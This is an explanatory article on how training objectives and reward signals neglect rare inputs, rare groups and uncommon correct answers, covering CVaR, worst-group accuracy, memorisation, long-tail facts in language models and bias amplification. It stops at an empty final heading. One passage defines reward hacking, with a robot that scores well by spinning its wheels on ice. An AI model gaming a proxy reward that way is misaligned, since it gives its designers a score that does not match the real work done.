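# How optimisation and reward signals suppress rare cases in machine learning

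## What training optimises and what counts as rare

Machine learning is the practice of building computer programs from examples or trial and error instead of hand-written rules. The program, or model, contains adjustable numbers called parameters, from a handful in a simple statistical formula to billions in a large language model. Training changes the parameters to raise or lower another number, the objective, which is usually an average over many examples or attempts. If a kind of case makes up one thousandth of the examples, it has one thousandth of the weight in that average, so a model can do badly on it while the objective looks excellent.

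Some of this damage comes from the data, which contain few rare cases. It is harder to tell whether optimisation makes the skew worse, and by how much.

The running example is a delivery robot that drives down ramps on its rounds. On 1 run in 1,000, the ramp is icy. The robot's sensors do not detect the ice in advance, so it must choose a speed without knowing whether the ramp is icy.

### Loss and gradient descent

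A loss is a number that measures how wrong a model's output is on one example. The plainest is the zero-one loss: 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right one. Training works on the average loss over a dataset of $N$ examples,

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell_i(\theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $\ell_i$ for the loss on example $i$. With the zero-one loss this average is simply the error rate. As Cho (2025), in *Machine Learning*, explains, the error rate is very hard to minimise directly, because a tiny change in the parameters hardly ever flips an answer and so gives no hint of which way to go. Practitioners therefore train on a smoother stand-in. For classification a common choice is the cross-entropy loss, minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. It is about 0.11 when that probability is 0.9 and about 4.6 when it is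 0.01.

Gradient descent is the procedure that does the minimising. It starts from an initial guess at the parameters, as *Learning Without Training* (2026) describes it, and repeatedly takes a small step against the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta).$$

The step size $\eta$ is the learning rate. Suppose a model has one parameter, its guess at how many minutes a delivery takes, and the loss is the squared error. Nine deliveries took 10 minutes and one took 60. At a guess of 0, the gradient is −30, so a learning rate of 0.1 moves the guess to 3, and the average loss falls from 450 to 369. Further steps bring the guess to 15, the mean. That guess is wrong by 5 minutes on nine deliveries and by 45 on the slow one, and gradient descent stops there because no other guess has a lower average loss.

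### Policies and rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a model with scores, called rewards, instead of a list of right answers. The model is a policy, a rule that gives each possible action a probability. At the top of a ramp, a delivery robot's policy might give 0.9 to full speed and 0.1 to a crawl. For a language model, the action is a whole answer to a prompt. An action or attempt earns a reward, and training adjusts the policy to raise the expected reward. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses a thermostat as a first example, with a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of its target and 0 otherwise. A rollout is one complete attempt sampled from the policy, which is one delivery run for the robot and usually one answer to one prompt for a language model.

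The reward for training a language model comes from two main sources. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to score answers. Its score is the reward. This suits a request such as "explain opportunity cost", where quality is a matter of judgement. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the answer. In Lambert's example, the task is to add up all primes below 20, and an answer of 77 earns 1 while any other answer earns 0.

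The update depends on each rollout's advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward of the current policy. *Staying in the Sweet Spot* (2025) describes the usual shortcut of sampling a group of answers and using their mean reward as the average. If three of four sampled answers are the correct 77, the mean reward is 0.75, so each right answer has an advantage of +0.25 and the wrong one has −0.75. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. If all four are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

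RLHF normally adds a brake. The KL penalty (after Kullback and Leibler, who devised the underlying measure of difference between distributions) charges the policy $\pi$ for moving away from a fixed reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it stood before this stage of training:

$$\text{objective} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta \sum_{y} \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

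Here $r$ is the reward, $y$ runs over the possible answers and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the reference policy splits evenly between two answers and training moves the split to 90:10, the sum is 0.37. With $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty is 0.037 in units of reward.

### Three meanings of "rare"

The icy ramp is a rare input, meaning an uncommon situation that the system has to handle. NPR's *Icy weather in Cambridge, England, interferes with delivery robot's path* (2022) describes a real case, in which a passer-by found a delivery robot stuck on an icy curb with its wheels spinning. In Chicago in March 2026, two robots from different companies crashed into glass bus shelters within two days. According to GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from 'edge cases,' scientists say* (2026), one company reported that three sensors had failed at once. The other blamed muted light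 and a remote operator's decision, and called the crash the first of its kind in more than a million miles of deliveries. These accounts do not cover training, so they illustrate rare conditions without showing that optimisation caused the failures.

Neglecting rare cases can be dangerous, since an uncommon situation may be the one in which a mistake does serious harm. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, say that a self-driving car as safe as human drivers would cover about 100 million miles per fatal crash. They see the same difficulty with rarity in diagnosing rare diseases and testing aircraft collision-avoidance systems.

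"Rare" can also describe people. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained a standard image model to tell blond from dark hair in 162,770 photographs of celebrities, of which 1,387 showed blond men. Test accuracy was 94.8% on average and 41.1% on the worst of the four combinations of hair colour and gender. Errors about hair colour do little harm, but a medical or hiring system with the same pattern would repeatedly make errors about the same people. People can also be in a minority because of their preferences. If nine raters in ten like short answers, a reward model with a single score for everyone will tend to favour short answers, and the tenth person, who needs the steps spelled out, gets a worse assistant.

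Rare cases also include uncommon correct outputs. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) gave a language model a colouring puzzle with six valid solutions. As RLVR training went on, the model became more accurate, but its correct answers converged on one of the six. This leaves users with fewer solutions to choose from. It also makes methods that sample many answers and pick the best less effective, because they depend on having different candidates.

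### Average, worst group and CVaR

The table below gives invented figures for the robot under two policies, one that takes every ramp at full speed and one that always crawls. The loss is the number of minutes a ramp takes. A fall takes 500 minutes, including the time to collect the robot and replace the order.

| Ramp | Runs in 1,000 | Loss at full speed | Stays upright? | Loss at a crawl | Stays upright? |
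|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 900 | 1 | yes | 2 | yes |
| Wet | 99 | 2 | yes | 3 | yes |
| Icy | 1 | 500 | no | 5 | yes |

The average loss at full speed is (900 × 1 + 99 × 2 + 1 × 500) / 1,000 = 1.598 minutes. It is 2.102 minutes at a crawl.

Worst-group accuracy splits the cases into groups, computes the accuracy on each, and keeps the lowest:

$$\min_{g}\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \mathbf{1}[\text{case } i \text{ succeeds}],$$

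where $n_g$ is the number of cases in group $g$ and the bracket counts 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Taking the three ramp conditions as groups, and staying upright as success, it is 0% at full speed and 100% at a crawl. (In practice nobody could estimate an accuracy from a single icy run; the table simply stipulates the outcome.)

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average outcome within a stated worst share of cases, so it needs no list of groups. With the losses sorted from largest to smallest as $\ell_{(1)} \ge \ell_{(2)} \ge \dots$, *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) gives the estimate as

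$$\text{CVaR}_{\alpha} = \frac{1}{\lceil \alpha N \rceil}\sum_{i=1}^{\lceil \alpha N \rceil} \ell_{(i)},$$

where $\lceil \alpha N \rceil$ is the number of cases in the worst share $\alpha$, rounded up. For the worst 1%, that means ten runs: the icy one and nine wet ones. At full speed CVaR is (500 + 9 × 2) / 10 = 51.8, and at a crawl it is 3.2. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 gives back the plain average, and a very small $\alpha$ leaves only the worst case. Reinforcement learning uses the same idea with rewards: *Return Capping* (2025) applies it to the total reward of the worst-performing share of runs.

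| Summary | Full speed | Crawl |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss (minutes) | 1.598 | 2.102 |
| Average accuracy | 99.9% | 100% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 0% | 100% |
| CVaR, worst 1% (minutes) | 51.8 | 3.2 |

A common textbook formula for CVaR can give the wrong value when several losses tie at the cut-off. The formula, which *Statistical Learning with Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) uses, takes the mean of all losses at or above the cut-off. In the full-speed column, the cut-off for the worst 1% is 2 minutes, but 100 runs reach it because of ties, so the formula returns 6.98. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) gives a version that also works with ties, defining CVaR as the smallest value of $t + \mathbb{E}[\max(\ell - t, 0)]/\alpha$ over all thresholds $t$. At $t = 2$ this equals 2 + 0.498 / 0.01 = 51.8, the correct CVaR.

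Training on average loss would pick full speed, and the other two criteria would pick crawling. The icy run still affects the average, supplying 0.5 of the 1.598 minutes, nearly a third. If a fall counted as more than 1,004 minutes, the average would favour crawling too. An operator with a large fleet who accepts the figure of 500 and cares only about total time is right to send the robots down at full speed, though someone standing at the foot of an icy ramp may disagree.

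Average loss, worst-group loss and CVaR do not show whether a policy has stopped producing uncommon correct answers. A policy that always gives the same valid colouring for a given puzzle has zero loss on every puzzle, so all three measures are zero.

### What the optimiser adds

A model may fail on ice simply because its training data held too little ice to learn from. To separate this from the effect of the objective, researchers can keep the data and change only what training minimises. Sagawa and colleagues did this with 4,795 photographs of waterbirds and landbirds against water or land backgrounds, of which 56 showed waterbirds on land. They trained two models under a strong penalty on large parameters. Minimising the average loss gave a worst-group accuracy of 21.3%, and minimising the loss on the worst group gave 84.6%, with no drop in average accuracy. The 56 photographs were therefore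 enough for a model to reach much higher accuracy than it did under the standard objective. The objective was not the only difference, though, because the second method also used a group label for every photograph. Changing the objective also did not always help. On the celebrity photographs, under standard settings, both methods fitted the training set almost perfectly and scored 41.1% on the worst group.

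If the robot had a sensor that could detect ice, it could crawl on icy ramps and run at full speed elsewhere. It would then average 1.103 minutes, which is better than either policy in the table. Changing the objective can't produce this improvement without a better sensor.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines reward hacking as optimising an imperfect stand-in for the true reward in a way that leads to poor performance on the true reward. For example, a robot rewarded for wheel turns could score highly by spinning its wheels on the ice. The full-speed policy is not reward hacking, because the table's losses are the real ones and the policy minimises their average. The distinction is less clear when the designer enters the wrong loss. If the true loss from a fall is 2,000 minutes and the designer enters 500, training still selects full speed,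 whose true average loss is then 3.098, against 2.102 for the crawl.

Measuring what the optimiser adds to an existing skew requires a baseline. For groups, one baseline is a separate model for each group. If a model trained on the small group alone does better there than the joint model, joint training has worsened results for that group in a way that scarce data cannot explain. In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) cite earlier theoretical work that makes this comparison, and they describe it as well known to practitioners that training often amplifies an imbalance as well as preserving it. For correct answers, the natural baseline is the policy before training. Suppose it gives one valid solution 60% of the time and another 40%. RLVR rewards both equally, so if training ends with a split of 99 to 1, the extra skew must come from something other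 than a difference in reward. d'Aliberti and colleagues attribute it to the dynamics of the optimisation, in which the policy samples the more common solution more often, so that solution receives more reinforcement and becomes even more common.

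## Why a good average can hide failure on rare cases

In the ramp example, the policy with the lower average loss fell on every icy run. Training tends to produce such policies if four conditions hold: training evaluates the model by a single average, each group counts in that average in proportion to its frequency, some available change to the model would improve common cases and worsen rare ones, and training keeps changes that improve the average. A small improvement on each common case can then outweigh a large loss on each rare one, because rare cases make up so little of the average.

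If group $g$ makes up a share $p_g$ of the data and has average loss $L_g$, the objective is

$$L(\theta) = \sum_g p_g\,L_g(\theta).$$

The average success rate can also be split into ordinary and icy runs, each weighted by how often it occurs. Suppose success now means arriving on time, and the robot manages this on 98.0% of ordinary runs (dry or wet) and on every icy one. Its average is 0.999 × 98.0 + 0.001 × 100 = 98.002%. A new speed setting raises the ordinary figure to 98.2% but makes the robot fail on every icy ramp. The failures on ice lower the average by 0.1 percentage points, while the improvement on ordinary runs raises it by just under 0.2. The average therefore rises to 98.102%, and training keeps the new setting.

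The gradient of the average loss weights each kind of case by how often it occurs, and gradient descent settles where the weighted gradients cancel. If one run in 1,000 is icy, the loss on icy runs can still be 999 times as steep at that point as the loss on ordinary runs. A small step would greatly reduce the loss on the icy run, but training does not take it because the combined loss on the 999 ordinary runs would rise by slightly more.

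Three of the premises simply describe ordinary training. The doubtful one is that helping common cases hurts rare ones.

### Why frequency alone sacrifices nothing

Suppose that a model can choose its output for each input separately. Training can then minimise each term of the sum on its own. Multiplying a term by 0.001 makes it smaller but does not move its lowest point. Give the robot an ice sensor, and let the best speeds be 10 km/h on ordinary ramps and 2 km/h on ice. With squared error, the objective is

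$$0.999\,(a-10)^2 + 0.001\,(b-2)^2,$$

where $a$ is the speed on ordinary ramps and $b$ the speed on ice. The minimum is at $a = 10$ and $b = 2$, and it would be there if only one run in a million were icy. Low frequency does no damage here because the two terms do not compete.

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) generalises this objection to covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes between training and use but the relation between input and answer stays the same. An extreme case is a robot trained on all ramps and then sent only to icy ones. The paper proves that, for a large set of such problems, ordinary training on the original data does as well on the new mix as any method can, with no extra weight on rare inputs. The proof assumes that the model is well specified, meaning that some setting of its parameters matches the true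 relation. When no setting does, weighting the examples can work better, which is one reason to consider objectives other than the plain average.

A method can have a large error on rare cases even when no other method does better. The paper's error bound is proportional to $\text{Tr}(I_T I_S^{-1})/n$, where $n$ is the number of training examples, and $I_S$ and $I_T$ are matrices that measure how much one example reveals about the parameters in training and in use, respectively. Suppose a robot has a separate parameter for each ramp condition, ice makes up 0.001 of its training examples, and it is tested only on ice. The trace is then 1/0.001 = 1,000, so the robot's error on ice is roughly what it would be with a thousandth of the data.

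So the frequency argument needs help from some further condition. Several will do.

### When rare cases do lose

**Shared parameters.** If the robot still has its ice sensor but its program has a single speed $w$ for all ramps, training minimises $0.999(w-10)^2 + 0.001(w-2)^2$, which gives $w = 9.992$ km/h. If half the runs were icy, it would give 6 km/h. A single speed cannot suit both conditions, and the rarer one gets the larger error.

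Neural networks share most of their parameters across inputs, but they can usually still learn different outputs for different inputs, and sharing can also help. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024) compared one model trained on two groups with a separate model for each, using forms of linear regression simple enough to analyse exactly. Joint training could widen the gap in error between the groups even when they were equal in size, so unequal frequency is not the only cause of such gaps. Some gaps remained however many parameters the model had. In another experiment, the researchers coloured images of digits red or green at random and flipped 5% of the red labels and 25% of the green ones. A single network trained on both colours had a much smaller gap in error than separate networks did, because it could learn the green digits from the cleaner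 red labels. A rare group gains from this kind of sharing when the common group follows the same rule.

A small model may lack the capacity to learn all of its training data, even if the inputs are unrelated. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, trained language models on web text mixed with 320,000 invented biographies. A model with 70 million parameters memorised almost none of the biographies when they made up a quarter of the mixture or less, and its accuracy began to climb steadily only above 30%. At a share of 20%, accuracy stayed near zero even when the researchers extended the training until the model had processed each biography about 3,000 times.

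A model's accuracy on a small part of its training data can jump at a threshold instead of rising in proportion to that part's share of the data. One explanation treats training as a knapsack problem, in which capacity goes wherever one more unit of it lowers the total loss most. Suppose, with invented figures, that one unit can lower the loss on web text by 0.02 or the loss on biographies by 0.05. When biographies are 20% of the data, the unit lowers the total loss by 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.016 if used for web text and by 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.010 if used for biographies, so it goes to web text. At 30%, the reductions are 0.014 and 0.015, so it goes to biographies. Larger models cross the threshold at a smaller share.

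Although biographies made up a fifth of the data, each one was rare, at about one part in 1.6 million of the mixture. Gu and colleagues found that removing a random portion of the biographies led models to memorise more of them in total, because each remaining one appeared more often.

A model can also fail on rare cases because it was trained too little. In the same experiments, as the share of biographies fell from 80%, the number of training steps needed to reach a given accuracy at first rose in inverse proportion, doubling when the share halved. Below about 40%, it rose much faster, exponentially or worse. Gradient descent also tends to learn majority patterns first, so stopping training early harms accuracy on rare groups the most.

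In the original problem, the robot has no ice sensor, so icy and dry ramps look the same in its inputs. A bigger model or a longer training run would not help, because the most it can learn is that any given ramp has a 0.1% chance of being icy.

Uncommon options can disappear even when a model has learned the correct probabilities, if a final step picks the likeliest option. *Calibrated Recommendations* (Steck, 2018) gives the example of a viewer who has watched 70 romance films and 30 action films, and a recommender with no other information. The cross-entropy loss is lowest, at 0.61, when the model gives romance a probability of 0.7. At a probability of 0.9, the loss would be 0.76. Training therefore leads the model to the correct 70/30 split.

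Suppose a recommender estimates that a viewer will choose a romance film 70% of the time and an action film 30% of the time. If it always recommends romance, it matches the viewer's next choice 70% of the time. If it picks genres at random in 70/30 proportions, it matches only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). To maximise accuracy, the recommender must therefore choose romance every time, despite the 30% chance that the viewer will choose action. That is sensible for a single recommendation, but in a list of ten the viewer would presumably like some action films.

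Information about individual films may not restore the balance. From a large set of film ratings, Steck estimates that viewers choosing within a genre are about 2.1 times as likely to pick its top film as its tenth. This viewer prefers romance to action by a larger factor, 0.7/0.3 = 2.33, so the tenth romance film still ranks above the best action film. The distortion arises after training, and Steck corrects it at that stage by re-ordering the finished list to bring its mix of genres closer to the viewer's history. This is expected to reduce accuracy somewhat.

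### What to do with a single example

The most obvious reason models fail on rare cases is that they have seen few examples of them. In the extreme, a model has seen a kind of case only once and can either memorise it or ignore it. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) argues that a model often has to memorise to predict well, although textbooks long treated memorising as a fault.

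Vitaly Feldman's long-tail theory treats data as a mixture of many subpopulations, such as birds of one species photographed from one angle. A few are common, and many are rare but together make up a large share of the data. In a dataset of $n$ examples, some subpopulations appear only once. Those with a true frequency near $1/n$ will probably appear again in use, so their examples are worth memorising. Others are so rare that the model will almost certainly never see them again. A learner can't distinguish the two kinds from a single example, so it must memorise both to capture the useful ones.

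Feldman defines how far a training method memorises the label $y_i$ of example $x_i$ as

$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr[h(x_i) = y_i \mid i \text{ in the training set}] - \Pr[h(x_i) = y_i \mid i \text{ left out}],$$

where $h$ is the trained model and the probability covers the randomness of training. If models label a photograph correctly 95% of the time after training on it and 15% of the time otherwise, its score is 0.8.

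In a numerical example, he draws 50,000 examples from 50,000 subpopulations in ten classes, where the $i$-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to $1/i$. About 17% of the examples are then the only one from their subpopulation. A learner that does not fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than that of the best possible learner, which is about 15%. This complicates the frequency argument, because one rare subpopulation hardly affects the average but thousands of them together do, so training a large model on the average favours learning rare cases.

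Limiting memorisation, for example through a strong penalty on large parameters, compression into a smaller model, or a privacy guarantee, can raise error more for small groups than for large ones. Feldman calculates the effect for two groups with equally varied members, one with 50,000 examples and the other with 10,000. The lowest achievable error is 1.8% for the larger group and 11.3% for the smaller. Capping memorisation at 0.5 adds about 1.5 points for the larger group and 3.5 for the smaller. In this model, the shortage of data accounts for 9.5 points of the gap between the groups, and the limit on memorisation accounts for another 2.

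Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on photographs. They trained thousands of networks, each on a random 70% of the data, and compared those that had seen a given training image with those that had not. This showed which training images the networks memorised and which test images each memorised image helped them classify. On CIFAR-100, a standard set of small pictures in 100 classes, they found 888 test images that depended noticeably on a memorised training image of the same class, and 774 of these depended on only one. They then removed the influential training images and trained new networks. Overall accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%, but accuracy on the 888 test images fell from 72.14% to 45.38%. Those images were 9% of the test set and accounted for nearly all of the drop in overall accuracy.

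This is good evidence that memorising single examples helps on rare subpopulations, though some of the effect has more to do with how people collected the dataset than with rare kinds of object. The strongest pairs were mostly near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. More than 80% of the pairs had weaker links, and most of those showed similar-looking but separate scenes. On ImageNet, a larger collection, the affected images were only 2.9% of the test set.

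*An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) tested the theory on language tasks, and a survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), counts the results as further support. The survey also warns that memorising can do harm when many labels are wrong, and that it is unclear how far some of the theoretical results apply to typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) proposes that memorising also helps because a model can combine rare features it has memorised separately.

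### Rare facts in language models

A language model cannot work out a poet's birthplace from general principles, so factual questions are a natural test of how it handles rare cases. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. The accuracy of BLOOM-176B, a large open model of the time, rose from 25% on questions with about 10 such documents to above 55% on those with about 10,000. People given the background text did best on the rare questions, so those questions were not simply harder. Kandpal and colleagues also retrained a smaller model without the relevant documents for some questions. Its accuracy dropped sharply on questions that had previously had many documents, which suggests that the documents caused the higher accuracy.

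Kandpal and colleagues estimated from the trend across model sizes that a model would need more than 10<sup>18</sup> parameters to do well on rare facts from memory. Letting the model look up relevant passages seemed more promising, and that advice has held up better than the estimate.

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) used 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to test separately whether a model has stored a fact and whether it can recall it. To test storage, they gave the model the article's text up to the missing fact and had it complete the sentence or answer a question. To test recall, they asked about the fact without the article, in two phrasings and in both directions (where a band first played, and which band first played there). A fact counted as known only if the model passed all four versions. The table shows the results for Gemini 3 Pro, with rare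 facts drawn from the least-viewed fifth of pages and popular facts from the most-viewed fifth.

| Gemini 3 Pro | Rare facts | Popular facts |
|---|---|---|
| Stored | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Recalled directly, of those stored | 63.3% | 84.6% |
| Gain in recall from reasoning first | 20.1 points | 11.3 points |

Multiplying the first two rows shows that the model could directly produce about 60% of the rare facts and 84% of the popular ones. If it had stored rare facts as often as popular ones, the 60% would have risen only to 63%, so limited capacity is no longer the main problem for facts like these. Calderon and colleagues suggest that recall stays tied to the wording and order in which a fact appeared in training. That would put rare facts at a disadvantage if they appear in fewer different contexts, though the experiment did not directly vary the number of contexts. The rare facts also came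 from little-read Wikipedia pages, which are far from the most obscure text on the web.

*Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on rarer information, drawn from web pages that a standard quality filter would discard. Its 1,094 questions cover details on which sources disagree, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on 26 or 27 August 1910, and each answer needed support from independent public sources. The best of the 32 models, Kimi K3, gave both answers on 52.4% of questions, gave only one on 45.3%, and failed on 2.4%. A test that accepted either answer would have scored it at nearly 98%.

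The models had probably already learned some of the accounts they left out. Reasoning before answering raised GPT-5.6 Sol's share of complete answers by 14 percentage points, even without access to outside sources. As in the 70/30 problem, the model seems to give the more likely account and leave out the other. In some of the smallest models, reasoning slightly lowered the share of complete answers.

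Pan and colleagues also counted how many documents in their collection supported each account. Models tended to give more complete answers when more documents supported the less common account, while more support for the common account was mainly associated with answers that gave only that account. These findings are only associations, because the developers of most of the models do not disclose their training data. Leaving out a less common account is also not always a loss, because the account may be a mistake that several sources have copied.

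## Bias amplification, defined and measured

Bias amplification occurs when a model's outputs are more skewed between groups or options than its training data. Suppose that 67% of the cooks in a set of training photographs are women, and that new photographs have the same mix. A model that labels 67% of the new cooks as women reproduces the skew, while one that labels 84% of them as women amplifies it. A recommender also amplifies bias when it suggests only romance films to a user whose viewing history is 70% romance and 30% other films.

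The remedy depends on whether a model reproduces a skew in its data or enlarges it. If it only reproduces the skew, its developers have to change the data or correct for the skew. If it enlarges the skew, part of the cause lies in training or in the step that turns probabilities into answers.

### The cooking photographs

The cooking figures come from an experiment in *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017), which trained a model on part of a set of about 60,000 photographs of 212 human activities and kept the rest for testing. For each photograph, the model had to name the activity and fill in its roles, such as who was doing it and with what tool. It scored these labels jointly, so recognising cooking could help it guess that an unclear object was a spatula, or that the cook was a woman.

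Zhao and colleagues defined the bias of an activity $o$ towards a gender $g$ as

$$b(o,g) = \frac{c(o,g)}{\sum_{g'} c(o,g')},$$

where $c(o,g)$ counts the photographs in which a person of that gender does the activity. For women and cooking, this score was 0.67 in the training data and 0.84 in the model's labels for new photographs. To get an overall figure, they took the gender with more than half of each activity and averaged the rise in its score. The result was 5.0 percentage points, and 7.2 for activities in which one gender had at least 70%. Fewer than half of the activities showed any amplification, so a minority of large increases drove the average.

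Their remedy changes how the trained model picks labels, without retraining it. It requires the share of men in each activity, across the whole batch of new photographs, to lie within 5 percentage points of the share in the training data. An algorithm labels every photograph, penalises labels that push a share out of range, and repeats this for 100 rounds. On the test photographs, this cut average amplification from 4.2 points to 2.5, while accuracy fell from 24.14% to 24.01%. It did not meet the requirement for every activity. The share of men among the cooks rose only from 16% to 20%, against a target of 33% that would itself have reproduced the skew in the training data.

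### Which way the influence runs

In *Directional Bias Amplification* (2021), Wang and Russakovsky re-examined a second experiment by Zhao and colleagues, on recognising objects in photographs of people. Men outnumbered women in the collection by about 2.5 to 1 but appeared in only 56% of the photographs with ovens, so they were under-represented there. But because 56% is more than half, ovens were skewed towards men according to the score. The model lowered men's share further, by 10 percentage points, and this registered as a reduction in bias.

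The score also mixes two kinds of error. Men appeared in 70% of the photographs with keyboards and in 83% of the model's labels for keyboards. Either the model found too many keyboards near men, or it labelled too many people near keyboards as men. Wang and Russakovsky separated the two and found that the model missed keyboards in photographs of men, so the increase came from its gender labels.

The model labelled 75.6% of people as men, when the true share was 71.2%. Wang and Russakovsky moved the cut-off for those labels until the model predicted about the right share, and average amplification on the original score fell from 4.0 points to 0.1. The batch constraints had only reduced it to 2.1. Nearly all of the measured amplification in this experiment therefore depended on the cut-off, which developers could change without retraining.

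Their own measure separates the two directions:

$$\text{BiasAmp} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}||\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{a,t}\big[\,y_{at}\,\Delta_{at} - (1-y_{at})\,\Delta_{at}\,\big].$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of groups, $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of task labels, and $|\mathcal{A}|$ and $|\mathcal{T}|$ are their sizes. The indicator $y_{at}$ is 1 if group $a$ and label $t$ occur together in the data more often than chance would predict ($P(a,t) > P(a)P(t)$), and 0 otherwise. The term $\Delta_{at}$ is the change in a conditional probability from the data to the predictions, which are marked with a hat. It is $P(\hat t \mid a) - P(t \mid a)$ for the influence of group on task, and $P(\hat a \mid t) - P(a \mid t)$ for the influence of task on group.

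The next table uses Wang and Russakovsky's example of 80 photographs, with invented predictions.

| Group | Photographs | Really painting | Model's label is "painting" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 40 | 30 (75%) | 36 (90%) |
| Men | 40 | 10 (25%) | 6 (15%) |

Photographs of women painting make up 30/80 = 0.375 of the total. If gender and painting were independent, the share would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the switch is 1 for women. The share for men is 0.125, which is below 0.25, so their switch is 0. The rate changes by +0.15 for women and −0.10 for men. The formula reverses the sign for men because a fall in their rate also increases the skew, so the score is (0.15 + 0.10)/2 = 0.125.

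The same calculation can start from the gap between the groups, which grows from 50 points in the data to 75 in the predictions. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026) measures amplification by this growth in a study of automated scoring, and breaks it down by type of error. In that study, amplification arises when a model gives undeserved high scores mainly to students who are not English learners and withholds deserved high scores mainly from English learners.

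Suppose the model also guesses gender, and labels the painter as a woman in 32 of the 40 painting photographs when the true number is 30. The influence of task on group is then (0.05 + 0.05)/2 = 0.05. Wang and Russakovsky point out that few systems need to guess gender, and that dropping the guess removes this kind of amplification. Reducing amplification in one direction can increase it in the other. They found that a captioning model designed to get gendered words right increased the influence of the person's gender on the rest of the caption for some objects.

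### A score of zero

If the model labels 30 women and 10 men as painting, its score is zero, but it still applies the label to three times as many women as men. The labels may also be wrong. The 30 women could include all ten who are not painting and only 20 of those who are, in which case the model would be wrong about half of the women.

Wang and Russakovsky's more serious case is COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Its bias amplification was close to zero at almost every cut-off for "high risk", but at all realistic cut-offs the share of people it wrongly classed as high risk differed greatly between two racial groups. Its training labels come from arrest records, so a model that matches them can reproduce past bias.

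Gaps in error rates do not measure bias amplification. *A Critical Review of Predominant Bias in Neural Networks* (2025) explains that these gaps do not show whether a model has strengthened or weakened a link found in its training data.

A score also depends on its baseline. Wang and Russakovsky had a language model fill in blanks in sentences about occupations, and measured how far the occupation influenced its choice of pronoun. The same outputs scored 0.137 against an equal split of "he" and "she", 0.037 (± 0.031) against English Wikipedia, which was part of the model's training data, and −0.125 against United States labour statistics. Only the Wikipedia comparison comes close to measuring amplification of the training data, and its result is barely distinguishable from zero.

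### When models amplify

Web photographs contain many skews at once, so for *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022), Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues built a task in which they controlled the skew. They took standard sets of small pictures, labelled a random half of the classes positive and the rest negative, and trained networks to tell the two apart. They then created two artificial groups by turning some of the pictures into photographic negatives. Because such scores vary a lot between training runs, they averaged most results over 20 random assignments of the classes.

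Hall and colleagues inverted positive pictures at a rate of $1/2 - \epsilon$ and negative ones at a rate of $1/2 + \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ ranged from 0 to 0.5 and set the skew. At $\epsilon = 0.3$, for example, they inverted 20% of the positives and 80% of the negatives. At 0, inversion carries no information about the class, and at 0.5 it identifies the class exactly. On pictures of clothing, the networks did not amplify the skew at either extreme, because at 0 there was none to amplify and at 0.5 it was already at its maximum. Between the extremes they amplified it consistently, and usually more as the skew grew.

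Hall and colleagues varied the network's capacity by changing its depth, its width, and its weight decay, a penalty on large parameters. Amplification was lowest at a middling capacity and rose on either side. They suggest that a small network relies on inversion because it is the easiest feature to extract. A large network can recognise both the object and the inversion, and may use the inversion to become more confident, which lowers its training loss.

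A weight decay of $5.2 \times 10^{-4}$ minimised amplification, while $1.9 \times 10^{-4}$ gave the best test accuracy, so a developer who tunes for accuracy alone may accept some avoidable amplification. Adding training data reduced amplification once the training set was large enough. Very small training sets also produced less amplification, perhaps because the networks overfitted and never learned the skew.

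Inverted pictures are easy to spot, which might explain much of this. To check, Hall and colleagues blended two pictures into one, with one showing the class and the other the group:

$$I = \eta\, I_{\text{group}} + (1-\eta)\, I_{\text{class}}.$$

When the group picture was faint (a low $\eta$), the networks weakened the skew. Once $\eta$ passed 0.5 and the group picture became clearer than the class picture, the score began to rise, and it became positive at larger values of $\eta$. Amplification therefore appeared mainly when the group was easier to recognise than the class. It also changed during training, because a network learns the easier signal first.

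The experiment gives good evidence about cause, because only the skew that the researchers introduced linked inversion to the objects. But it covers only two classes and two groups of pictures. Applying its finding by tuning a model for low amplification also requires group labels.

### Image generators and language models

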